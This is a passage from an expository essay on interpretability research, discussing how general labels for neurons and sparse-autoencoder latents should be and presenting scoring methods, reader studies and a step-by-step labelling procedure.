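Choosing a label by F1 can mislead. If the unit fired on only 45 of the 150 other dogs, "poodle" would score 0.56 and "dog" 0.58, so "dog" would be chosen even though the unit would be three times as likely to fire on a poodle as on another dog. "Dogs, especially poodles" would describe the unit better than either label.

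The choice of test pictures matters just as much. Suppose the 300 other animals were all wolves and foxes, and the original unit fired on 120 of them. "Animal" would then score 0.75 and "dog" 0.71. "Dogs and their wild relatives" would score exactly the same as "animal", because the test contains no cats or birds to distinguish the two labels.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using a different collection of annotated photographs each time. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. Two other neurons were labelled "plant" with one collection and "potted plant" with the other, so how general their labels were depended on the collection. Zhang and colleagues found a rule for a latent associated with the letter "b" that scored 0.93 on held-out words, but its F1 on the model's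 whole vocabulary was 0.55.

The activation threshold can also change how general the label should be. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes a latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activates strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and apparently weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Its label would be "Golden Gate Bridge" if the threshold is high enough to exclude the weak activations, and something like "San Francisco landmarks" if it is low enough to include them.

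### How automatic labels go wrong

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand. The usual method is to have one language model write a label for a latent from texts that activate it, then have another model use the label to predict which new texts activate the latent. The label's score depends on how often these predictions are correct. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method on a large scale.

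Many scores for concept labels can't detect when a label is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores on units whose correct labels they knew. They made each label too narrow by deleting half of its positive examples at random, or too broad by adding an equal number of false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five did so reliably: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Precision, which is what people measure when they look only at the pictures that activate a unit most, never fell when the label became too broad. (The paper calls this measure "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

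Plain accuracy is a poor measure for choosing a label because most units seldom fire. In the example, "dog" correctly predicts the unit's behaviour on 96% of the pictures and "animal" on 69%. If we add 99,000 pictures with no animals, on which the unit doesn't fire, the figures become 99.96% and 99.69%.

Randomly chosen counterexamples have a similar weakness. If a latent for poodles is labelled "dog", a random text will rarely mention a beagle, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The research group EleutherAI therefore proposes testing labels on texts that activate similar latents. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and they look for counterexamples that closely resemble the activating sentences. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model score labels from 1 to 5, where 4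 means slightly too broad and 1 means uselessly broad, and separately checks whether the label covers each example.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a unit that responds to the phrase "under one's belt" but was labelled "belt". Texts written to match that label mostly fail to activate the unit. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well activations separate texts written to match a label from ordinary texts. The average score was 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.46 for one of about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely and that the labelling model misses the finer distinctions.

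Labels can also be too narrow, and may score higher as a result. In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automatic labels by hand and rejected 19, seven of them for being too broad or too narrow. For 27 latents, they then compared automatic labels with careful ones written by researchers. A language model used the labels to guess which sentences activated each latent, and was right 85% of the time with the automatic labels but only 58% with the researchers' labels. For one latent, the automatic label was "so far" and scored 97.5%, while the researchers' label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the researchers' labels were more accurate, and that their qualifications led the scoring model to guess wrong. That is plausible, but they also wrote the criteria by which they judged those labels better.

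For some latents, no ordinary label fits at any level. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, without using a label. Among 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, since people judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate their latents to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts. Absorption could produce this pattern, since a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on poodles has poor recall for "dog". On average, latents in larger dictionaries fired on a smaller share of the new texts.

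Even a label with a high F1 may not distinguish its latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that people had labeled. The latents had only 235 different labels, 82% shared a label with at least one other latent, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because the 101 latents came from 18 layers and a network may represent plural nouns in many layers. But the annotators' notes show that some of these latents responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, a restriction the label left out.

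McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch labels that are too general to distinguish similar latents. The test uses two sets of texts, one where only the first latent fires and one where only a similar latent fires. A language model tries to tell the sets apart using only the first latent's label. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. If a dictionary contains thirty latents for different kinds of dog, the label "dog" would fail this test for every one of them.

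### Red or scarlet

In a related argument about causes, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. His example was a pigeon trained to peck at red things. Yablo held that when the pigeon pecks at a scarlet tile, it does so because the tile is red rather than because it is scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Coloured" would be too general, because the pigeon ignores blue tiles.

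By this standard, the unit in the example fires because the picture shows a dog. It would also fire for breeds other than poodles, but not for just any animal.

James Woodward later connected proportionality with interventions, which are deliberate changes to one thing to see whether another changes. With a network, a researcher can easily replace the poodle in a photograph with a beagle, then with a cat, and leave the background alone. If the unit keeps firing for the beagle and stops for the cat, "dog" is the proportional label. This is better evidence than F1 on ordinary photographs, where dogs often appear on lawns, so a unit for lawns may look like a unit for dogs.

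It is also possible to change the unit itself and watch the output. Puri and colleagues raise or lower a unit's activity while a language model writes, and measure how often the text then contains the concept in the label. Their faithfulness score is

(largest share − share with the unit off) / (1 − share with the unit off)

If 4% of the texts mention dogs with the unit off and 20% do at the most effective setting, the score is 0.17. That is about the average reported for latents, so most labels give little information about how a latent affects the output. The score alone also can't determine how general the label should be, because every text about a poodle is also about a dog. The researcher would have to check whether poodles became more common relative to other breeds. If dogs became more common and the balance between breeds stayed the same, "dog" would be the right level, as in Park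 and colleagues' definition of a direction for a broad category.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to the proportionality argument in 2012, saying that a cause need not be proportional to its effect, so the tile's being scarlet did make the pigeon peck. This seems right about causes, but it doesn't settle which description is more useful for predicting the next peck. Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that whether a description is proportional depends on which alternatives one considers. If every other tile is blue, "scarlet" explains the pecking as well as "red" does. Similarly, an experiment that only ever replaces poodles with cats cannot show whether "poodle" or "dog" is the better label.

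A proportional cause may also lack a convenient name. If the pigeon also pecks when somebody tickles its chin, the description that covers exactly the right cases is "red or tickled", which sounds more like a list than an explanation. For a latent affected by absorption, the equivalent description is "dogs other than poodles". If a unit fires strongly for poodles, moderately for other dogs and weakly for wolves, no single level of generality is proportional.

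Which label is proportional depends on the effect being explained. The same picture of a poodle can lead a network to answer "animal" to one question and "poodle" to another, and the breed matters only to the second answer. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that seven of the 50 latents they checked were better described by the words the latents make more likely than by the texts that activate them. But for one of these seven, a label describing the input scored 85.5%, while a label describing the effect, that the next word would concern applications, scored 55%.

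### What readers can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran an early study of how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, or with example pictures. People who saw concepts had to mark which of them were present, and everyone had to say which of four scenes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
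|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 s | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 s | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 s | 64% |
| Example pictures | no such task | 12 s | 60% |

In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took longer and overlooked more when explanations contained more concepts, but they predicted the model's answer about equally well with 8 concepts as with 32. Explanations that used concepts were hardly better than those that used examples. When people could choose between explanations of different length and accuracy, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. That limit rests mainly on stated preferences, because nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. The participants also knew little about machine learning.

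The study varied only the number of concepts, but this is connected to their level. One explanation of a "bedroom" prediction contained 37 concepts, including "sofa", "chair", "armchair" and "ottoman", and these four all counted against a bedroom. A single concept such as "seats" could replace them with little loss. "Furniture" would be too general, because it would also cover beds, which counted strongly in favour. So it is reasonable to merge narrow concepts only when they push the prediction in the same direction by similar amounts.

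A familiar concept can still be a poor explanation if the network can barely detect it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of a pretrained network and scored them, adjusting for how rare each category is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. For birds, the median was 2.3% for concepts such as colours and parts, and 65.9% for species. Toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to learn than bathrooms, so it is doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first detecting a toilet. These results come from one kind of network and two sets of concepts, and do not compare broad concepts with narrow ones.

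### When to move away from the basic level

These studies don't establish that people understand a network better through basic-level labels, so the argument for such labels is indirect. Readers share the basic-level vocabulary, and they learn much more from "chair" than from "furniture". Xie and colleagues add that "snowy egret" means more to a non-expert who has first read the word "bird". These are good reasons to use a basic-level name when several labels fit a unit about equally well, but not when the basic-level name fits badly.

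Finer labels are better for birdwatchers and other readers who know the subject. They are also necessary for questions about similar classes, because the label "dog" can't explain why a model predicted "beagle" rather than "poodle". Xie and colleagues mention questions such as what breed a golden retriever would be if its fur were black, which can't be answered at the level of "dog".

A broad label is right when the unit responds to a broad category. A unit that fires on every animal should be labeled "animal", even if most of the pictures that activate it show dogs. If the category has an unfamiliar name, the label can include examples. Few readers know what Passeriformes are, but "perching birds, such as sparrows and crows" is accurate and clear.

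Some units need labels that combine several levels of generality. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in a bird classifier that responds to certain species, to birds of certain colours and to particular parts of birds. A label combining all of these scored higher than labels limited to whole birds or to parts. This is partly automatic, because a search over more concepts can still choose any label available to a narrower search. A combined label should therefore score clearly higher to justify its length.

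### A procedure for choosing the level

These tests can be combined into a procedure for a single unit.

1. **Write the candidates.** Include a superordinate, a basic and a subordinate name, taken from what the intended readers call the pictures. Add at least one label from outside the taxonomy, such as "fur" or "lawn", and fix the length of all the labels in advance.
2. **Collect new test inputs.** Use none of the inputs that suggested the labels. Include close alternatives at every level: other breeds for "poodle", wolves and cats for "dog", and plants and toys for "animal". Weight the results by how common each group is in ordinary data, or the F1 scores will reflect the researcher's selection.
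3. **Measure the fit.** Report the firing rate for each group, and F1 for each label at several thresholds. Keep the best label and any others within a margin set beforehand, such as 0.05. In the first example, only "dog" survives. If the unit fires on 90% of poodles and 30% of other dogs, both names survive and the label should mention the difference.
4. **Intervene.** Replace the object with a close alternative and keep the rest of the picture the same. If the label is supposed to explain the network's output, change the unit's activity too. Drop labels that fail.
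5. **Compare similar units.** Use McCann's discrimination score, and add detail to any label that fits the neighbours equally well. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this costs about 32 times as much as an ordinary score, so it may be practical only for units that matter to a particular question.
6. **Test the surviving labels on readers.** Give each group of readers one label and ask them to predict whether the unit fires on new inputs. Choose the label with which they predict best. If there is no clear difference, choose the basic name.

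The first five steps also need a control, such as the partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). If "dog" scores best as often for units from these autoencoders as for units from a fully trained one, the result reflects the pictures and the scoring more than anything the trained autoencoder learned.

Researchers can test the procedure against the much easier rule of giving every unit the basic-level name that fits it best. They could label a few hundred units both ways and have new readers predict from the labels when each unit fires. If readers did equally well with both sets of labels, the procedure would not be worth the extra work. If it helped mainly with units from large dictionaries, where latents tend to be narrower, that would suggest using basic-level names for small dictionaries and finer names for large ones.
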